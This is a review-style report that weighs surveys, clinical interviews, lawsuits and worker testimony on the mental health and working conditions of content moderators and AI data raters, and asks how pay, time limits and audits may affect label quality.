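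Moderators in both surveys reported how often they saw something distressing at work. In the first, those who saw it daily scored 3.35 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it less than monthly, after adjusting for age, sex, location and time in the job. In the replication, the gap was 4.68 points. The researchers call this a dose-response effect, meaning that more exposure goes with more distress. In the replication, however, distress appears to be higher mainly among moderators with daily exposure. Those with weekly or monthly exposure scored only about 0.2 points higher than those who rarely or never saw anything distressing.

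Spence and colleagues also asked about the workplace. Moderators who talked to colleagues about difficult material scored 3.83 points lower on distress, and those who got feedback on how their work might help users scored 3.08 points lower. Those who felt bad about taking breaks scored 3.49 points higher. When the researchers added these answers to the analysis, the gap for daily exposure shrank from 3.35 points to 1.07 and was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that supportive colleagues and feedback reduce the harm from exposure.

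The data do not fully support that conclusion. The margin of error around the smaller gap runs from −1.41 to 3.55, which includes the original gap of 3.35. The analysis did not test whether exposure is less harmful for moderators who have support, which it would need to do to show that support protects them. As the researchers suggest, feeling bad about breaks may also be a symptom of distress.

The replication looked at coping and wellbeing services instead. Moderators who coped by avoiding problems, for example through denial or drinking, were more distressed, and those who tackled problems directly were less distressed. Moderators who used the company's wellbeing service had fewer trauma symptoms but not significantly less general distress. Moderators who worried about confidentiality were more distressed whether or not they used the service.

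Half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved, which fits the research on emotional labor. They no longer had to stay polite to customers, which may have helped. But the company had also designed a wellbeing service specifically for its moderators, and people who found the change unbearable had probably already left.

### Questionnaires checked against clinical interviews

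*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) combined questionnaires with diagnostic interviews. Microsoft funded the research but, according to the paper, had no role in the design, analysis or publication. One sample was 166 moderators, recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The other was 45 people in the Seattle area, of whom 19 were moderators and 26 were data labelers or tech-support workers who did not expect to see distressing material.

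| Share above the cutoff | International moderators (166) | US moderators (19) | US data labelers and tech support (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Depression | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Physical symptoms | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Hazardous drinking | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |

The two US groups had similar pay, hours and education. Moderators had significantly more physical symptoms, and the comparison group drank more, but the differences in PTSD and depression could be due to chance. Almost a third of the comparison group scored above the cutoff for depression. Gauthier and colleagues note that customer-support workers often deal with frustrating problems and strict schedules, so the comparison may understate the harm from moderation. The paper doesn't report the labelers' results separately, although they are the closest match to ordinary raters in any of these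 studies.

Interviewers with clinical training then assessed the US participants. Five of the 19 moderators had scored above the questionnaire's cutoff, but only one met the interview criteria for current PTSD. Three moderators and no comparison workers had a current mood disorder. Eleven moderators (58%) and seven comparison workers (27%) had a history of major depression. Nobody had assessed the moderators before they started the job, so some of that depression may have predated it.

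Two of the paper's most striking results are weaker than they sound. It reports that moderators were eight times as likely as comparison workers to have a current mood disorder, but this is based on three cases among moderators and none in the comparison group, and one more case in either group would change the ratio a great deal. It also reports a very large difference in interviewer-rated PTSD severity (1.5 standard deviations), but interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma. All 19 moderators qualified through their work, but only one comparison worker did, and the comparison group's average of 0.04 implies that the other 25 were counted as zero. The moderators averaged only 5.61 on a scale that goes up to 80.

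The finding of one PTSD case among 19 people is just as uncertain, because it is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from almost zero to about 26%. The disorder can be severe. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a 35-year-old woman who came to a Barcelona clinic after five years as a moderator. She had daily panic attacks, nightmares and an intense fear for her son's safety. She had no psychiatric history, and therapy and medication helped only partly.

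At a follow-up three months later, one moderator and no comparison worker had PTSD. The groups no longer differed significantly in mood disorders or physical symptoms, but moderators reported more unwanted memories from work. Three months is a short time to track a condition that may build up over years; a study of a resilience program for moderators lasted 18 months.

### Current and former moderators in Africa

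Abdelkadir and colleagues surveyed 134 moderators from 12 African countries and interviewed 15 of them. The average CORE-10 score was 21.9, about twice the 10.69 in Spence and DeMarco's sample. Abdelkadir and colleagues concluded that African moderators have worse mental health than moderators elsewhere.

Part of the gap comes from differences between the samples. In the African sample, 62% had left the job, whereas everyone in the comparison sample still worked for the company. Counting only current TikTok moderators in Africa, who averaged 17.2, reduces the gap from 11.2 points to 6.5. The African moderators also saw distressing content more often. About 66% saw it several times a day, while 28.7% of the comparison sample saw it daily. The researchers recruited through moderators' online groups, with help from their members, and acknowledge that this may have biased the sample.

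The percentages in the two papers are even harder to compare. Spence and DeMarco put 24.4% of moderators in the "moderate-to-severe" range, and Abdelkadir and colleagues put 55% in "moderate-to-severe" or "severe". Only the first figure includes people with moderate distress. When they are included in the African study, the figure for current TikTok moderators is 64%.

A score may also mean different things in different countries. Gonzalez and Matias strongly discourage using questionnaires to compare countries unless they have been validated for that purpose. Abdelkadir and colleagues cite evidence that a longer version of the CORE-10 is acceptable in Kenya. This supports using the questionnaire there, but it does not show that a score of 17 in Kenya reflects the same distress as a 17 in the Philippines. Given the size of the gap, current African moderators are probably more distressed than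 the comparison sample, but the survey can't show how much of the difference is due to the region rather than the company or the content.

The paper also reports that 78% of Meta moderators had severe or moderate-to-severe distress, against 47% of TikTok moderators. But all 49 Meta respondents had left the job, because the researchers did not recruit current Meta moderators, whom the company might be watching closely. At TikTok, former moderators scored higher than current ones (21.1 against 17.2), so comparing all Meta and TikTok respondents would mix the effect of the platform with the effect of having left.

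The 47% figure actually matches the 34 former TikTok moderators, 16 of whom were in the two highest ranges. Among all 78 TikTok moderators, the share was 38% (30 people). Among former moderators alone, Meta's still scored about 4.8 points higher on the CORE-10. A regression that adjusted for exposure, employment, drug or medication use and other factors reduced the difference between platforms to 0.6 points, which was not significant. A real difference is still possible. Moderators may take drugs or medication because the job distressed them, so adjusting for that use could hide some of the harm.

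Abdelkadir and colleagues interpret the higher scores of former moderators as evidence of lasting damage, but distressed moderators may also be more likely to leave the job. Unemployment seems to matter as well, since former moderators who had found other work scored 4.1 points lower than those who had not.

The interviews suggest causes of distress besides the content. Interviewees described job advertisements that mentioned customer service or translation, and pay too low to afford an outside counselor. Some said that company counselors passed on private information to managers. One man whose work permit had expired dreaded meeting a police officer when he went to the shops. The researchers chose interviewees partly for their detailed survey answers, so the interviewees' experiences may not be typical. The regression did not include pay, permits or supervision, so the researchers could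 not use it to compare the effects of these problems with the effect of exposure.

### The Kenyan diagnoses

In December 2024, lawyers in Nairobi filed medical reports on more than 140 former Facebook moderators who were suing Meta and Sama. Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, had diagnosed them with PTSD and other conditions. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that 144 of the 185 claimants had volunteered for an assessment, and that Kanyanya classed 81% of those 144 as having severe PTSD.

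That is about 117 people. Even if none of the other 41 claimants had severe PTSD, the rate would be 63%. But these people were suing over harm from their work, so they were more likely than other moderators to be ill. Claiming damages can also give people a reason to emphasize their symptoms, although an examination by a psychiatrist offers some protection against this. The diagnoses are stronger evidence about these individuals than a questionnaire would be, but they cannot show how common PTSD is among moderators in general, because nobody examined those who had not sued.

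It is also hard to separate the effects of the content from those of everything else that had happened to the claimants. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *PTSD, depression and anxiety* quotes an affidavit in which Kanyanya stated that the claimants had stopped moderating about a year before he examined them. Symptoms that last that long are serious, but the claimants had also lost their jobs, and the migrants among them accused the companies of trafficking them to Kenya for forced labor, according to The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*. The Seattle moderators, only one of whom had PTSD, still had jobs. More than half earned at least $90,000 a year, and they averaged under five hours a day on distressing material.

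In *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, Muthoni reports on a further suit for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings. In *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (November 2026), Ngugi describes renewed pressure on the company over moderators who say the job damaged their mental health.

### Exposure or organization

Spence's two surveys link distress to how often moderators see disturbing material. Gauthier and colleagues argue that workplace culture, ongoing stress and coping also affect the risk. The studies measured exposure differently, so their conclusions do not necessarily conflict.

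| Study | Question about exposure | Exposure in the sample | Link with distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spence and colleagues | How often? | 41% daily, 16% less than monthly | Daily group 3.35 points higher, or 1.07 after adjusting for workplace support |
| Spence and DeMarco | How often? | 29% daily, 44% less than monthly or never | Daily group 4.68 points higher |
| Gauthier and colleagues | How many hours a day? | Typically four hours or less | No significant link |
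| Abdelkadir and colleagues | How often, on a seven-step scale? | 66% several times a day | 0.90 points higher per step |

Most of Gauthier and colleagues' moderators would probably belong in the "daily" group in Spence's surveys, so their study can't detect a difference between daily and monthly exposure. Spence's surveys, in turn, can't distinguish one hour a day from six. Both sets of results could be right if distress rises when disturbing material becomes part of every working day, and an extra hour then makes little difference.

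Gauthier and colleagues may also have missed a real harm from extra hours. They acknowledge that the range of hours was narrow, perhaps because employers had set limits. In their international sample, each additional hour a day was associated with 0.27 more points on the PHQ-9, with a margin of error from −0.12 to 0.65. If the true figure were at the top of that range, going from two to eight hours a day would add almost four points, a large increase on a scale where a score of 10 suggests major depression.

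The analysis may also have understated the effect of violent videos on depression. It adjusted for how upsetting moderators found their unwanted memories from work, which was one of the strongest predictors of depression in the international sample. If violent videos cause depression by leaving people with such memories, this adjustment hides some of the harm.

The evidence for workplace culture is fairly limited. Moderators who thought their company cared less about wellness were more depressed in both samples, but did not have significantly more PTSD symptoms. Culture did not predict either condition three months later. Negative thoughts and avoidant coping were better predictors of both, and ongoing stress predicted depression. However, the questionnaire on negative thoughts covers beliefs such as "I'm a loser", so it partly measures depression itself. The three-month analysis also did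 not adjust for how ill people were at the start, so people who were already depressed may simply have stayed depressed.

The African study offers some support for both explanations. Its regression links more frequent exposure to more distress, with a gap of about 5.4 points between the lowest and highest levels of exposure. Its interviews mostly concern pay, permits and management. The two causes overlap, because a manager who raises the quota also increases the number of violent videos each moderator sees.

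The link with exposure is the better supported of the two, because three of the four studies found it in very different groups of workers. It may not be entirely causal, since distressed moderators may find more of the material upsetting and so report more frequent exposure. Employers could test the causes by randomly assigning some teams fewer hours of distressing work and others more breaks and time with colleagues. Companies that employ raters could then learn whether a daily limit on disturbing tasks is enough or whether they also need to change how they manage people.

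### Decision quality

None of these studies measured whether moderators' decisions were accurate, consistent or honest, so they cannot show whether a moderator with depression or PTSD makes more mistakes. The closest result comes from Spence and DeMarco, who found that a third of moderators thought the wellbeing service had made them more productive, but someone can become more productive by deciding faster and getting more decisions wrong.

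In interviews by Abdelkadir and colleagues, a former TikTok moderator said that a tool that grays out parts of an image made violations easy to miss and hurt her accuracy, which is relevant to experiments on blurring. A former Meta moderator said he coped by treating a road crash as funny and unreal, and another said that things that should never be normal had come to seem normal. Like deep acting, these reactions could lead raters to label violent material as less severe, but the researchers did not compare any of the accounts with the moderators' decisions.

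Companies may already have the accuracy data needed to test whether distress affects moderators' decisions. Spence and colleagues note that employers can expect moderators to classify more than 95% of items correctly, and employers can enforce that target only by checking decisions. Independent researchers could link those checks to questionnaires that the same moderators fill in every few months, and see whether accuracy falls after distress rises. The employer should never see an individual's answers, because moderators who believe that company counselors report to managers are unlikely to admit to symptoms on a form that their manager might read.

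## Surveys and first-hand accounts of AI training work

Most people in the mental-health studies moderated social media, but raters and other data workers have described their own jobs in a union-backed survey, in essays and in interviews with journalists. Their accounts describe time limits, unpaid hours and sudden dismissals in much more detail than the clinical studies do. Several workers think these conditions made their answers worse, but no one checked their labels to find out.

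### A survey of US data workers

The Alphabet Workers Union-Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025). They tested the questionnaire on union members, then shared it on social media and through worker networks. The study ran from April to July 2025. Respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

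Raters at GlobalLogic were campaigning with the union for better pay, so the union had an interest in the results. Recruitment is a bigger problem because, as in Spence's first survey of moderators, workers with a grievance may have been more willing to answer. With 160 people drawn at random, a result of 50% would usually be within about 8 points of the true figure, but that margin doesn't account for this bias. The number of vendors makes it unlikely that the complaints all come from one badly run company.

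The median wage was $15 an hour, for a median of 29 paid hours a week. AWU-CWA and TechEquity convert this to $22,620 a year, which assumes 52 weeks of work at both medians and leaves out other income, though 55% of respondents had at least one other job. Independent contractors earned more per hour than part-time employees ($20.50 against $14.60), but they lack basic rights such as a minimum wage and overtime pay.

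| Condition | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Wait at their computers for tasks at least three hours a week | 66% |
| Receive pay when no tasks are available | 30% |
| Receive no pay for training | 26% |
| Receive no pay for qualification tests | 53% |
| Have experienced a suspension | 31% |
| Have health insurance through their employer | 23% |
| Have no mental health support from their employer | 62% |

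Unpaid waiting lowers the real wage. Someone who works 29 paid hours a week at $15 an hour makes $435. Three unpaid hours of waiting reduce the hourly rate to $13.59, and eight reduce it to $11.76. Only 22 respondents had worked out their own hourly pay with waiting included, and 16 of them (73%) believed it had fallen below the minimum wage at some point.

Vendors often use automated systems that suspend workers who miss a target, and 88% of suspended workers received no pay while suspended. A former worker for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, waited three months until a manager stepped in, and concluded that an automated flag had been the only reason for the suspension. Only 14% of workers called the standards for keeping their jobs completely clear. A rater who fears suspension but does not know what triggers it has a reason to give whatever answer looks safest. Researchers have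 examined this incentive in studies of audits and targets.

### Time limits and training

Many vendors set an average estimated time for each type of task. Of the 69% of respondents who had to meet these times, more than half (at least a third of the whole sample) said the times were often too short to do the task accurately.

One Telus worker described having five minutes to check a YouTube video for rule violations, even if the video lasted three hours. If the check took ten minutes, the worker was paid for only five. Two Telus workers in the study earned $14 an hour. At that rate, taking ten minutes would cut their pay to $7 an hour, below the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Workers can avoid this loss only by watching less of the video.

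Time limits could also lead testers to label less honestly. The former Outlier worker did adversarial testing in two-hour slots, and testers earned nothing unless they made the model fail in that time. A tester with five minutes left has a strong reason to report a borderline reply as a failure. The worker did not report doing this, but a bonus for finding failures would be less risky if testers were also paid for honestly reporting that the model had not failed.

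More than 60% skipped or escalated tasks at least occasionally because the time was too short, and 33% did so every week. Skipping protects the accuracy of a rater's own labels, but someone else may then have to do the task under the same time limit. If careful raters keep skipping the longest items, the people most willing to rush could end up labeling them.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity state that 87% of respondents regularly receive tasks for which they lack adequate training, but this figure seems to include everyone who did not answer "never". 46% said it happened at least several times a week, including 20% who said it happened several times a day. Another 37% answered "sometimes", defined in the questionnaire as at least once a month.

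Workers gave examples of how poor guidance affects labels. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using guidelines that did not cover many of the replies that came up. A fact-checker in Florida described instructions that were rewritten three or four times in a row, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work.

Some instructions would lower the quality of feedback even from rested, well-trained raters. In late 2024, Google stopped encouraging raters to skip specialized material they did not understand and told them to rate the parts they did understand. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater and union member, said that raters who did not know something had to ask Google's own model, Gemini, instead of doing independent research. A label produced this way partly reflects Gemini's judgment. It may look like the work of a tired or careless rater, even though the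 rater followed the instructions exactly.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity conclude that workers' lack of control over their work makes AI systems riskier. That is plausible, but they collected opinions about accuracy and did not examine any labels.

### Health cover and disturbing material

Only 23% of respondents had health insurance from their employer. Some of the others relied on Medicaid or bought their own plans. But a counselor is harder to afford on $15 an hour, and few employers offered other support. About 22% of respondents had access to teletherapy, 11% had paid wellness time, and 1% had a cap on the time they spent with sensitive material.

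Employers had asked 70% of respondents to sign a form consenting to such material. Most said they could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their job if they refused to sign. A formal right to opt out may not help much. A Telus worker who had watched videos of people dying thought that opting out might leave them with no tasks. Another worker, who has complex PTSD, kept working and stayed silent for fear of being fired.

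Precarious work can cause distress even when the material is harmless. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's MTurk platform, complained most about suspensions and bad clients. She and others left their computers on at night and started work at 3 a.m. when a good job appeared. A questionnaire about disturbing content would miss this strain, as would a label audit that did not record the time of day.

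### A chat operator in Nairobi

*The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor* (Asia, 2025) is the clearest account of a data worker whose job required him to display emotions. Michael Geoffrey Asia trained for a career in air cargo but could not find a job, so he became a data labeler at Sama in Nairobi. Because the pay did not cover his family's needs, he took a second job as a text chat operator for New Media Services. His testimony describes the chat job and draws on interviews with seven colleagues. He wrote it for the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project that publishes data workers' accounts of their industry. The Distributed AI Research Institute, the Weizenbaum Institute and Technische Universität Berlin fund the project.

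The job was advertised as creative communication with customers, but Asia held romantic and sexual conversations with them under invented names. He usually had three to five profiles open at once, and on a single day he might play a 24-year-old lesbian student and a 30-year-old gay man. Operators on other shifts used the same profiles, and customers were not supposed to notice the change, so he had to read back through each chat to learn what his character had already said.

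The company paid Asia $0.05 for each message that met a required length. To match the US survey's median of $15 an hour, he would have needed to send 300 messages an hour, or one every 12 seconds. A dashboard showed a live count of his messages, and the company tracked his response time and how engaged the customers were. Falling behind could lead to warnings, fewer assignments or dismissal.

Asia could not refuse or skip a chat. When a man asked him for sex, he had to reply as a willing woman and hide his discomfort, an extreme form of surface acting. A confidentiality agreement kept him from telling even his wife what he did, and she thought he was answering technical support tickets. He told strangers that he loved them while working a few meters from where she and the children slept.

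Asia found it harder over time to separate himself from the roles. The platform sometimes asked operators to prove they were human. When it asked him, he panicked and defended whichever character he was playing, insisting that he was a "real woman". This is the only point in the testimony where playing a role distorted his answer to a separate question. If the same thing happened to a rater who had to stay in character while scoring a chatbot, the score might reflect the character's opinion instead of the rater's.

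Asia reports isolation, guilt and trouble sleeping, and says he lost the ability to feel love for his wife. The chats may not have been the only cause. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that he also labeled pornography frame by frame for eight hours a day before starting his chat shift. He was behind on his rent, and he considered the deception a sin. His account shows how these pressures can combine in one person's life, but we can't tell from it how much harm having to express affection would have done in a better-paid job with no explicit material.

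### Whether the chats trained AI companions

Asia suspects that the company used his conversations to train AI companions, which are chatbots that play a friend or lover. He also wonders whether customers thought they were already talking to one. The company never told him, so he bases these suspicions on things he saw at work, each of which could have a more ordinary explanation.

| What Asia observed | What he suspects | Another possible explanation |
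|---|---|---|
| Customers asked if he was real and tested him | They believed they were talking to an AI companion | They knew that dating sites can contain bots |
| The company recorded his messages and tracked customers' engagement | It used the data to train chatbots | It needed the records for pay and targets |
| Operators took over one another's chats unnoticed | A hidden system was learning from the handovers | The chats had to continue across shifts |

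The preface to Asia's testimony states as fact that he trained AI companions, but the main text calls this a suspicion. Koebler describes him as the human labor behind AI sex bots, which is also more definite than Asia's own account. The difference matters for data quality because, if Asia is right, a developer may have trained chatbots to imitate affection that he did not feel when he wrote the messages. If he is wrong, his testimony is still strong evidence about emotional labor, but it concerns a chat service that may have had nothing to do with AI. He was not rating anything during the chats in either case.

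### Sama, OpenAI and what followed in Kenya

Sama, the company where Asia labeled data, also labeled abusive text for ChatGPT's safety filter. TIME reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had hired Sama for this work in late 2021 and that the Kenyan workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. According to TIME, Sama ended the work in February 2022, months early.

Three workers told TIME that Sama expected them to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama put the number at 70. A worker would have about two minutes per passage at 250, compared with almost eight minutes at 70. Some passages ran to more than 1,000 words, which take most people about four minutes to read. If the workers' highest figure is right, they could not have read the longest passages in full without falling behind.

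Low pay and disputes with workers continued after that contract. Hellerstein reported that moderators for TikTok, Meta and ChatGPT were demanding that the companies face up to the harm the work does to people (*In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, 2023). Cockerell again found underpaid workers behind AI models (*In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work*, 2025). Nabiswa reports that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for conditions they call exploitative (*Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*).

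Asia is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan organization that campaigns for better pay, benefits and mental health services. The association held one of its largest events in Nairobi in February 2026 to recruit members. It also wants to end strict confidentiality agreements. This would help researchers too, because workers who can't discuss their job even with their families are unlikely to answer survey questions about it.

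In November 2026, Perrigo reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama had told creditors in a letter that it was closing down and selling its assets. If Sama's quality-control records are lost, it will be much harder to settle the dispute over the pace of the OpenAI work or to find out how accurate the labels were.

### Professionals who train AI

AI companies now also recruit professionals such as lawyers, bankers, scientists and screenwriters, who have much more bargaining power, at least in theory. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, reports rates of $100 an hour or more, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) puts the top rates at $150 or more. These recruits write difficult prompts, ideal answers and the rubrics that other workers use for grading. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists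 training the AI models that might replace them* compares the work to editing because it involves judging whether a text is clear and accurate.

The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of these workers for a 2026 feature in The Verge. Many had worked for Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. Mercor had them install Insightful, a program that tracked their working time to the second. The program could mark time as unproductive, and Mercor could then deduct that time from their pay. It also prompted workers to confirm they were still working if they stopped typing for a few minutes. A screenwriter and single mother said the surveillance meant that time spent making coffee or stretching a sore back went unpaid.

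Data companies say they need such software to count hours accurately and to stop workers from secretly using AI. In some cases it made the count less accurate. One television producer turned the tracker off while reading instructions, and worked unpaid when he went over the target time, because he had seen colleagues disappear after admitting that they were slow. His records would have understated how long the tasks took, and managers relying on them could easily have concluded that the target was reasonable and cut it further.

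A retail expert's job was to write requests that AI models could not handle. Her target time fell from eight hours per task to five, and then to three and a half. She turned off Insightful, asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to write a prompt that would defeat them, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human. Of these accounts, hers most directly links working conditions to data quality. Her story is more believable because she admitted to something that could have got her fired. But it doesn't show how many others did the same, or whether her prompts were worse than the ones she wrote alone.

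Projects can also end with little or no warning. In November 2025, Mercor closed Musen, a project for Meta that had employed more than 5,000 people at its peak. Business Insider reports that Mercor had recently told workers the project would last until the end of the year. Mercor then offered them a place on another project, Nova, which paid $16 an hour instead of $21. According to VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, a contractor who accepted found the tasks nearly identical.

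Mercor told Business Insider that the publication's account, which included a pay cut and short notice, was inaccurate, but would not say which details were wrong. It added that it tells workers from the start that projects are temporary. Meta declined to comment. Mercor later told Dzieza that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler, in an essay that Longreads excerpts, writes that companies hired and fired her on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor responded that it tries to give as much notice as it can.

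Poor management is only part of the explanation. Dzieza describes a cycle that starts when a developer finds that its model is weak in a subject such as chemistry. The developer orders data from a company like Mercor, which recruits chemists. The work stops while the developer tests the first batch, and often restarts with different instructions. If the new tasks take longer than the price allows, the data company cuts pay or shortens the target times. The chemists may then have less time for each task while they are learning new rules.

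Workers usually know the developer only as "the client". Projects have code names, and contracts forbid anyone who works out the client's identity from telling colleagues. This secrecy makes it harder for experts to use their experience to negotiate better pay. It may also affect quality, since someone writing an ideal legal answer has to guess how much to explain if they don't know whether the product is for lawyers or the public.

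### What workers value

Many workers want to keep these jobs. Respondents to the US survey valued remote work and flexible hours, especially if they had children or other caring responsibilities. Thirty-four percent reported a disability. One contractor had left a job on a university campus after catching COVID three times, with worse symptoms each time, and thought that working online was safer. Some workers also made friends with colleagues they never met in person.

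Flexibility can leave workers with less power to object to poor conditions. Someone who can't work outside the home has few alternatives when a vendor shortens the time limit. Workers with better options may leave early, which could make surveys of current workers hard to interpret because those who stay need the job and put up with more.

Some workers are paid well. Dzieza spoke to a playwright who made $10,000 a month. Another worker, a struggling writer he calls Katya, enjoyed her first Mercor project, in which she experimented with chatbots and wrote ideal answers. That project ended within days, and a later one paid $8 an hour less for harder tasks. A GlobalLogic rater also liked the work while she was building expertise in judging a model's accuracy and tone, but then her employer started giving her different tasks every day. Letting raters stay with one type of task might therefore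 improve both their wellbeing and their labels, though some would probably get bored.

### What testimony can establish

Testimony can show that a practice exists. Asia's account includes screenshots of the job advertisement and of a form in which applicants agreed to handle adult content. Accounts from unconnected workers are hard to dismiss when they agree, and workers for Telus, Outlier and Mercor all described losing pay or working for free after exceeding a time limit. Testimony is also the best source on how the work feels. A burnout questionnaire would not have revealed that Asia had come to feel he was reading a script when he told his wife he loved her.

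A union's survey can't show how common these problems are among all data workers. Suppose that 20% of all data workers think their time limits are too short, and that these workers are four times as likely as the rest to answer the survey. They would then make up 50% of respondents. Recruiting thousands more respondents through the same channels would not fix this. Researchers would need to invite a random selection from a vendor's full list of workers, including those who had left.

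Workers also have trouble judging their own error rates, and several said that they never learned why a client had rejected their work. How rushed raters feel may be a poor guide to their accuracy, since someone who feels fine may have been misreading a rule for weeks. To find out whether short time limits cause mistakes, a vendor could give randomly chosen raters twice as long for the same tasks, without cutting their pay, and compare their accuracy with that of other raters on gold questions that resemble both easy and difficult items.

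## Fieldwork on targets, audits and honest labels

Raters who fear a penalty may report the answer they think the client wants instead of their own view. Researchers who interviewed and observed workers at labeling companies have described how this happens. None of them compared labels with what raters privately thought, so their studies can explain the pressure to guess what the client wants but not how many labels it changes.

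### One picture from instructions to client review

For *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed 25 annotators in India, 10 people who managed annotation projects and 12 practitioners who relied on annotated data. Most of the annotators labeled images for self-driving cars. One said his team had to mark the grass beside the road, and the client rejected the work because the team had not separated dry grass from gravel. The original guidelines did not mention this distinction, and it was hard to see in some pictures.

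Field studies have covered each stage a picture goes through at a company, though no study followed a single picture through all of them. Suppose a rater can't tell whether a pale strip beside a road is dry grass or gravel.

A worker's doubt can go unrecorded if the task offers no way to express it. Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, examined 210 instruction documents and interviewed 55 people, mostly workers on three platforms in Venezuela and at a labeling company in Buenos Aires. Many platform tasks allowed only two answers. Some had a third, but it was narrowly defined. In a task on race, for example, workers could choose "ambiguous" only if they could not identify the race of the person in the image. Platform workers also had no way to send comments to the client, so gaps in the instructions might never be fixed.

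Next, the rater decides how long to look at the strip. Companies in Wang and colleagues' study based daily targets on annotators' average speed and commonly raised them once most people could keep up. One annotator's target rose from 30 images a day to 40, 50 and finally 65. In an eight-hour day, that cuts the time per image from 16 minutes to just over seven. Corrections to rejected work did not count toward the target.

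Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) found similar pressure in *Making Data Work Count*. The first author spent 160 hours observing two annotation centers in India. The centers tested how many items annotators could label in an hour and proposed that number to the client as the target. In one project, annotators labeled 50 items an hour in the test, but the client pushed for 60 to 70. A senior manager complained that clients ignored how hard it was to keep up the same pace all day.

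Annotators at the centers who were unsure of a label often tilted their screens toward a colleague to get a second opinion. This probably made their labels more accurate, but the company's records credited each label to one person, so they didn't show when a colleague had disagreed.

In one case, an annotator named Teju had to decide whether two products were the same, but she could not tell if one of them was a movie or a game. Her colleagues took turns reading the descriptions, and nobody was sure. One of them, Ram, advised her to skip the item, because if their accuracy dropped they would have to sit through a meeting and a lecture. Skipping the item, though not a false report, hides that several people had studied it and found it unclear.

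Skipping can also make a rater look more accurate. Suppose that 10 items in every 100 are unclear, and that a rater gets 95% of the clear ones and 60% of the unclear ones right. The rater's accuracy is 91.5% if they label everything and 95% if they skip the unclear items, even though the labels they do give are no better.

Quality checks can remove the doubt too. If the rater called the strip grass and a checker changed it to gravel, the centers would record an error by the rater, even if both answers were reasonable. Managers there rated each annotator from 1 to 4, using an accuracy rate based on these errors, speed, and a "goodwill" score that covered things like compliance and flexibility.

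Wang and colleagues describe three rounds of checks. One person reviews every label, a senior checker reviews a sample, and the project manager does a final check. Accuracy was usually around 98% by the end, and some annotators said their companies demanded no errors at all. These percentages measure how well the labels match the judgment of checkers and clients, so if all the checkers mistake dry grass for gravel, the company will count "gravel" as correct.

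A checker who is also unsure can pass the question up. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, did fieldwork at labeling companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia and interviewed 24 people there and elsewhere in the industry. In Buenos Aires, a question went from the annotator to a reviewer, then to a team leader, a quality analyst and finally the client. If anyone along the way settled it, nobody higher up would hear about it. The companies rarely recorded who made these decisions or why.

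In the grass case, the annotator pointed out that the distinction didn't matter where there was a fence, because the car would never get that close. Others dismissed this as laziness. The client sees the picture last, and once the team has made the client's correction, the strip is labeled "gravel" and someone using the data can't tell that anyone hesitated.

### Guessing what the client wants

Raters may try to guess the client's view even when they are free to use their own. A potential client gave the Buenos Aires company a video of a gas station and asked the team to count the vehicles, using categories the team chose. The team was soon unsure whether to count SUVs as cars and whether ambulances needed a separate category. Nati, the quality analyst, told Miceli and colleagues that the team tried to guess what the client would value most, because the client was testing several companies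 and planned to hire the best.

Elisabeth, a reviewer on the team, recalled an earlier project in which she was certain of her interpretation until the client rejected it. She concluded that she had been wrong all along. If she accepted the correction as a clearer statement of the rule, her later labels were honest.

Most annotators in the study did not feel that anyone was imposing answers on them. In Sofia, workers sorted faces by sex, age and ethnicity, and decided whether people were over 65. Ali, who managed the project, said this was easy if you zoomed in on the face. He was probably overconfident, but his labels could still have been honest.

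Fear is more prominent in Miceli and Posada's account. One document said that the client valued raters' individual opinions, but warned that anyone who gave low-quality responses would be "banned and not paid". A rater could not tell whether an unusual opinion would count as low quality. Gonzalo, a Venezuelan worker, described the same problem in a task on hate speech. He thought the client would not consider "kick the latinos out" hateful, although he pointed out that a Latino would read it differently. He also knew that the client would mark a mismatch as wrong. This is the clearest conflict between a rater's judgment and the expected answer in any of these studies, but Gonzalo did not say which label he gave.

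A ban could cost workers money they had already earned, because the platforms paid out only once a worker had accumulated $5 to $12. Workers earned about $20 a week on average, far above the Venezuelan minimum wage. Olivia, who has diabetes and pays for her own insulin, said she could not risk losing her only income. Another worker, Rodolfo, said his platform expelled people even when they had followed the instructions thoroughly.

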